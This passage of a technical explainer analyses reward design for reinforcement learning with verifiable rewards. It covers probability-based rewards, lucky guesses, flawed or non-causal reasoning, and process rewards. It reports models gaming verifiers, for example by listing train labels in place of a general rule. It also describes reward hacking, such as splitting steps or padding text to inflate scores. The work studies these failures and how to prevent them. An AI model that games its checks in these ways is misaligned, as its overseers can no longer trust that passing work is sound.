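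An option that takes less compute is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the answers whose embeddings are close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does this to estimate a model's uncertainty, and adds the question to each answer first so that short answers keep their context. Used as a reward, this method would carry the risk noted earlier for search queries, since "4% lower" and "4% higher" are opposite choices with similar wording.

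### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use an answer key but do not compare the model's answer with it. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model reason, puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go, and uses the probability the model assigns to that reference answer as the reward.

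To see why this works, split a response into the reasoning z and the answer string a, and let a\* be the reference string. Suppose a\* is the only correct string, so the reward is 1 if a = a\* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Only a\* contributes to the inner sum over possible answers, so the expression reduces to the probability the model gives a\* after reasoning, averaged over its possible reasoning. Rewarding that probability therefore gives the same expected reward as sampling an answer and checking whether it exactly matches a\*.

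If a chain of thought for the baker question leaves the model 90% likely to write 39, an exact-match verifier returns 1 in 90% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always returns 0.9. As with soft rewards from a separate verifier, the average reward is the same and the noise is lower. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate never has higher variance than the exact-match estimate.

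The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big)\big]$$

VeriFree's update has one part that reinforces the reasoning and another that trains the model to write the reference answer after it. Both are weighted by the probability the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, still train the model to write 6 at full strength, which teaches it to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree barely trains the model to write 6, because 6 is improbable after that reasoning, so the weight is small. When Zhou and colleagues trained with JEPO on general questions, the reasoning shrank until the model wrote almost nothing but the answer.

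VeriFree still has to find where the reasoning ends. It cuts the text just before the last character of the opening answer tag, because the tokeniser might merge that character with whatever follows. Cutting after the whole tag made training unstable.

On MMLU-Pro, the method matched training with a model-based verifier, scoring 46.9% against 47.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 67.2% against 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the verifier's reward also penalised answers longer or shorter than the reference. MMLU-Pro is also multiple choice, so it doesn't measure how well the models phrase their own answers.

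#### When several strings are right

The derivation fails when more than one string expresses the right choice. The probability of the choice is then a sum over all of those strings, and VeriFree counts only one of them. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and the model can also write 1.6:

| Chain of thought | Probability of "8/5" | Probability of "1.6" | Probability of the right choice | VeriFree reward |
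|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in fractions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Works in decimals | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The reasoning in decimals is more likely to lead to the right choice but gets a seventh of the reward. Exact string matching has a similar fault, and Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the false positives of model-based verifiers for the false negatives of exact match.

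A model can adapt by learning the answer key's notation, but only if the key is consistent. In one of Zhou and colleagues' training examples, the model answered "Cepheid variables" and the key's answer was "cepheid variable stars". Nothing in the question indicates which wording the key will use.

To measure the loss from using a single reference answer, Zhou and colleagues collected other correct answers to the questions in MATH-12k, a training set of competition problems. A stronger model wrote the answers and Math-Verify checked them. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these added answers slightly improved its results on four mathematics tests. A single reference was therefore nearly enough, at least in mathematics, where wording varies less than in free text. Adding answers this way also requires a verifier, which the method was meant to avoid.

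#### Averaging over the tokens

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can reduce it to nearly zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens in their main experiments. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Replacing the mean with the product in *RLPR*'s set-up, which has longer answers, reduced accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

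The mean is no longer the expected reward of any check on the answer, and it can rank responses wrongly. Take the reference "4% lower" from the question about the shop's prices, and treat it as three tokens. Two chains of thought might give these probabilities:

| Reasoning concludes | "4" | "%" | "lower" | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is 4% higher | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
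| The price has dropped by 4%; the model would start its answer with "a drop" | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The wrong conclusion gets the higher mean because it shares two of the three tokens with the reference. ROUGE-L had the same weakness earlier.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and replaces negative results with 0. This baseline score is the same for every response to a question, and GRPO already subtracts the group average, so the step can matter only where the result would have been negative. Removing the step still lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

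To see how often the reward ranks responses correctly, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each question. They kept 50 general and 50 mathematics questions that had both right and wrong responses. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half:

| Reward | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.61 | 0.95 |
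| Model-based verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mean token probability | about 0.90 | at least 2% above the verifier |

For a verifier that returns either 0 or 1, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so the rules' AUC of 0.61 on general questions means a J of only about 0.22. The probability reward has a far higher AUC on those questions and roughly the same AUC as the rules in mathematics. But these results come from fixed responses to 100 questions, and AUC ignores the size of the differences between rewards, which GRPO uses.

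The advantage was smaller in training on general questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 56.1% on four general benchmarks when trained with RLPR, 54.7% with rules and 52.6% with VeriFree. VeriFree also scored lower than a model trained with a verifier, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' own tests. The two papers used different models, prompts and graders.

Yu and colleagues also see a benefit for mathematics, because they consider 199 a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. Both answers are wrong, however, and Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding near misses can stop a model from improving. Token probabilities also don't measure numerical closeness. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 201 shares two digits with 200 and 199 shares none, although both differ from 200 by 1. Adding the probability reward to a rule-based one raised accuracy by 4 points on TheoremQA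 and lowered it by 1 point on Minerva, another set of science and mathematics problems.

The reference's wording matters least for option letters and whole numbers, which can each be written in essentially one way, but rules already check those well. It matters most for free text, where the human labels suggest that the probability of one imperfectly worded reference is still a better guide than string rules, though a correct paraphrase will often receive a lower reward than it should.

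## What a reward on the final answer leaves out

However carefully a program checks the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Three responses to the baker question might look like this:

| Working | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 57 = 39 | 39 | 1 |
| 12 × 8 = 86, and 86 − 57 = 39 | 39 | 1 |
| "Probably about 40, so I'll say 39" | 39 | 1 |

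The second response contains two mistakes that cancel out, and the third is a guess. If a fourth response ends in 49, the update reinforces the other three, including "12 × 8 = 86".

### Lucky guesses

On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it earns 0.001. Suppose a model solves a question in a share s of its attempts and guesses blindly among n possible answers in the rest. The share of its right answers that are guesses is

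$$\frac{(1-s)/n}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

| Possible answers | Solves 5% | Solves 20% | Solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Sampling until an answer passes doesn't lower these shares. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* similarly argues that imperfect checks, such as unit tests, limit accuracy however many attempts a model gets.

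These figures overstate the problem for training. If the model solves a four-option question 20% of the time and otherwise guesses, its pass rate is 40%, so in a large group right answers get an advantage of +1.22 and wrong ones −0.82. A solved response always gets +1.22, while a guess is right a quarter of the time and gets −0.31 on average. Training therefore discourages guessing on average, unless the model's reasoning does worse than chance, as it might on a question with a tempting wrong option.

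Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let u be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning and v the chance after incorrect reasoning. If p is the share of responses with correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

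$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(u-v)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect: } -\frac{p\,(u-v)}{\sigma}$$

If u is greater than v, the update makes correct reasoning more likely. The final answer is in effect an imperfect test of the reasoning, with a Youden's index of u − v.

But v is an average over all the incorrect reasoning a model writes. A shortcut gets a positive advantage whenever it succeeds more often than the group as a whole, so at a pass rate of 40%, training reinforces a shortcut that works 60% of the time. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that outcome rewards favour such shortcuts whenever the training questions allow them, because the shortcuts are simpler than the full reasoning. The resulting model does well on familiar questions but fails on unfamiliar ones.

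### Right answers with flawed solutions

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read models' solutions step by step to find out how common flawed solutions are. They call a right answer with a flawed solution a false positive, although the verifier hasn't misread the answer. They counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step or contained a logical, calculation or conceptual error, but ignored mistakes that the model went on to correct. Logical errors were the most common flaw, and harder benchmarks had a larger share of flawed solutions.

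They also compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 AIME problems. Oat-Zero had learned from a reward for right answers alone, while the other version was Qwen's own instruction-trained model. Each wrote 256 solutions per problem, and a reward model picked one. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed among these | Right and sound |
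|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 27 | 7 (25.9%) | 20 |
| Instruction-trained | 25 | 4 (16.0%) | 21 |

Oat-Zero led on correct final answers but trailed by one problem on sound solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reward, which ignores the steps, may have contributed to the flaws. But the difference is only three flawed solutions, and Oat-Zero didn't start from the instruction-trained model, so this is weak evidence that answer rewards make reasoning worse.

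Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training. Their measure adapts Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K requires a response with both the right answer and correct reasoning. If D of G sampled responses have both, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose that three of ten responses have the right answer but only one reasons correctly. Pass@5 is 92% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

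This difference matters in a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. As K grows, the Pass@K of Qwen2.5-32B catches up with that of a version trained with the DAPO recipe and overtakes it on some tests, which suggests that training only made existing solutions easier to sample. Wen and colleagues also had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning. With this check, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024, which means that many of the original model's successes at large K had come from faulty reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

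The judge is the weak point of this argument. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting flawed solutions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which their judge finds no errors. In a second experiment, which depends less on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on reasoning from different stages of the training run. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, and training on the finished model's reasoning made the original nearly as good as the finished model.

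Even after 400 steps, when the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, only about 70% of its right answers to the median question had correct reasoning. A group in which every answer is right produces no update, so a reward on the answer can't correct the reasoning in the other 30%.

### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

A chain of thought can also be correct without having any influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this influence by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

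$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A CIR near 0 means the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start as at the end.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning would lead someone else to an answer. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o mini then answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if both answers agree and 0 otherwise.

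Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a set of checkable puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate.

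That comparison is better evidence than CIR itself, which depends on where in the text the decisive step comes. Suppose one step raises the probability of 39 from 5% to 95%, a divergence of 0.71 bits. If the step comes nine tenths of the way through, CIR is 0.64. If it comes after one tenth and the model spends the rest of the text checking, CIR is 0.07, though the answer depended on the reasoning just as much.

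*Correlation or Causation* (2025) is more favourable to RLVR. It found that reasoning had a stronger causal link to the answer in models trained by RLVR than in distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's responses. Both results can hold, because Yu and colleagues compared models before and after training, and many of their puzzles did not need written reasoning.

#### Leftover reasoning

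A model can keep writing reasoning that it doesn't use, because training makes text that accompanies right answers more common even when the text didn't help produce them. Much the same happened to the favoured wording in the softmax example.

Suppose that early in training, half the responses list the known quantities first. Those responses are correct 60% of the time, and the others 40%. The pass rate is 50%, so listing the quantities has an average advantage of +0.2 and becomes more common. Later, the model learns to find the answer without the list, and responses with and without it are both correct 95% of the time. The list's average advantage is then 0, so training no longer reinforces it but doesn't remove it either.

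A length penalty would discourage text in the chain of thought that doesn't contribute to the answer. It would also push the model to fit the reasoning it does use into fewer words, which could make that reasoning harder to follow. Without a penalty, a reader can't assume that a given step contributed to the answer.

### Right verdicts without the reasons

When there are only a few possible answers, a model can learn to pick the right one without learning to justify it. In *NormWorlds-CF*, Zhang (2026) tests this with small artificial rule systems. In one system, a rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, but an overriding rule permits entry for an emergency rescue. Alice is an apprentice on such a rescue, so the correct verdict is "permitted". A proof certificate must name the decisive rule and the rule it overrides. A falsification certificate must reject a wrong verdict, such as "forbidden",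 and identify the error and the evidence against it.

Zhang fine-tuned a model on different parts of the solutions:

| Training targets | Verdicts | Proofs | Falsifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Answers and proofs | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers, proofs and falsifications | 98% | 97% | 95% |

The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show what an answer reward would do. The zeros also look worse than they are, because the first two models had no falsification certificates in their training data and a certificate counted only if every field was right. The model trained on answers alone still identified the faulty rule in 56% of cases.

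A separate experiment did use GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared two versions of a rule system and reported what an edit had changed. One reward required the whole report to be exact, another mainly checked the change in the verdict, and Zhang's own method gave partial credit for each part of the report. These are averages over three runs:

| Reward | Change in verdict reported correctly | Edit correctly classed as relevant or irrelevant | Groups with equal rewards |
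|---|---|---|---|
| Exact report | 61.0% | 79.0% | 44% |
| Verdict only | 74.3% | 70.3% | 32% |
| Partial credit | 74.7% | 78.1% | 11% |

With the verdict-only reward, the model learned to report relevant changes too often, including when an edit had only reordered the facts or added irrelevant ones. Partial credit mostly avoided this problem and also left fewer groups without an update. With every reward, fewer than half of the model's reports were completely correct.

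### Lists in place of rules

Sometimes the problem is visible in the final answer, but the verifier doesn't test for it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A verifier that only checks the answer against the given trains accepts this list, because every label is right.

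To catch such lists, the researchers rename the trains and cars and test the same answer again. The red-car rule still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. They used this test on 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Answers that passed only with the original names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
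| OLMo 3 32B | 0 |

Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the other models did it. But GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the cases, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR had none. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary verifier and the other with the renaming test. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the two tests separated after about 250 steps and ended 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The scores stayed together in the copy trained with the renaming test, so a better check of the final answer prevented the gap without anyone grading the reasoning.

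### Grading the steps

A verifier has to examine the steps when the flaw is only in the working, as in the baker response with two cancelling mistakes. A process reward scores each step and adds up the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as denser than outcome rewards, but harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. If every correct step earned a point, a model could earn more by splitting 12 × 8 = 96 into four lines.

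People can grade steps, but only slowly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of expert work, including several rounds of review, to grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, grading DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses would take about 13 million hours.

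They then tested 29 models as graders. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores 50%:

| Grader | Balanced accuracy on steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% |

Weak graders accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's two reported scores imply that it caught only about 14% of the incorrect steps. Newer models may do better, but a model trained against any model-based grader may still learn to exploit it, as described earlier for judges of final answers.

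Averaging step scores can also give too much credit to a solution that fails as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

Reward models trained to score reasoning steps may not score them on their own merits. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models' scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning. The models scored lucky guesses about as high as sound solutions, and good reasoning with a slip at the end about as low as nonsense.

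One method makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each step and rewards steps after which the predicted answer stays stable. It doesn't need labels for the steps. But a model that is confidently wrong can also have a stable answer, so the method combines this reward with one for the final answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that matters

Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the answer reward, which generally raised both measures without lowering accuracy. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they tested a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gain remained. CIR has a similar weakness, since a model could raise it by writing filler before the decisive step.

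A small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 worked examples from a stronger model raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training. The examples contained the reasoning but not the final answers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, reward influence more directly, using gradients to estimate how strongly the prompt affects the reasoning and how strongly both affect the answer. In the first version, the model learned to raise this score by writing until it approached the 2,048-token limit. The researchers fixed this by repeating the measurement with shuffled text, which has no meaning, and removing whatever influence remained. They report an average accuracy gain of 5.5% over their baselines, but those baselines learned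 from a text-similarity score, so the gain doesn't show that the method beats an ordinary answer check.

### Making lucky answers rarer

An easier remedy is to ask for an answer that is harder to guess. If the question about the shop's prices asks for the percentage instead of an option letter, a blind guess is almost never right. Verification then takes more work, because answers that are hard to guess are often hard to normalise too.

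Another option is to ask several versions of the question, for instance with a 30% rise and cut instead of 20%, and give the reward only if every answer is right. Suppose that a model with a sound method gets each version right 90% of the time, a guesser gets 25%, and their errors are independent:

| Versions | Sound method passes | Guesser passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
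| 2 | 81% | 6% | 75 points |
| 3 | 73% | 2% | 71 points |
| 4 | 66% | 0.4% | 65 points |

Two versions of a problem best separate sound work from guesses. Beyond two, adding versions rules out more sound work than guesses. Each version also needs its own response, unless the answer is a rule or program that the verifier can apply to every version, as in the train test.

Formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so two mistakes can't cancel out. But the formal statement must also match the original one, and Wang, Yang and colleagues describe translating ordinary mathematics into formal language as a significant challenge. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A careless translation can turn a hard statement into a trivial one, and the checker will still accept a valid proof of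 the trivial statement.

### When the final answer isn't the product

For some tasks, the user wants the text itself. If the user asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every complete response ends with the same conclusion. D(y) is then the same for good and bad proofs, so a reward on it produces no update. The verifier has to judge the argument instead. Pandit and colleagues required each step to be both correct and supported, so "X follows from Y" earned no credit if the solution hadn't justified Y.

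Explanations pose the same problem, but there is no formal checker for them. A student who asks why a 20% rise and a 20% cut leave a price 4% lower already knows the final answer. SR would measure whether the explanation leads a reader to that answer. But Yu and colleagues point out that a text can score well even if it omits necessary steps, and those may be the steps the student needs.
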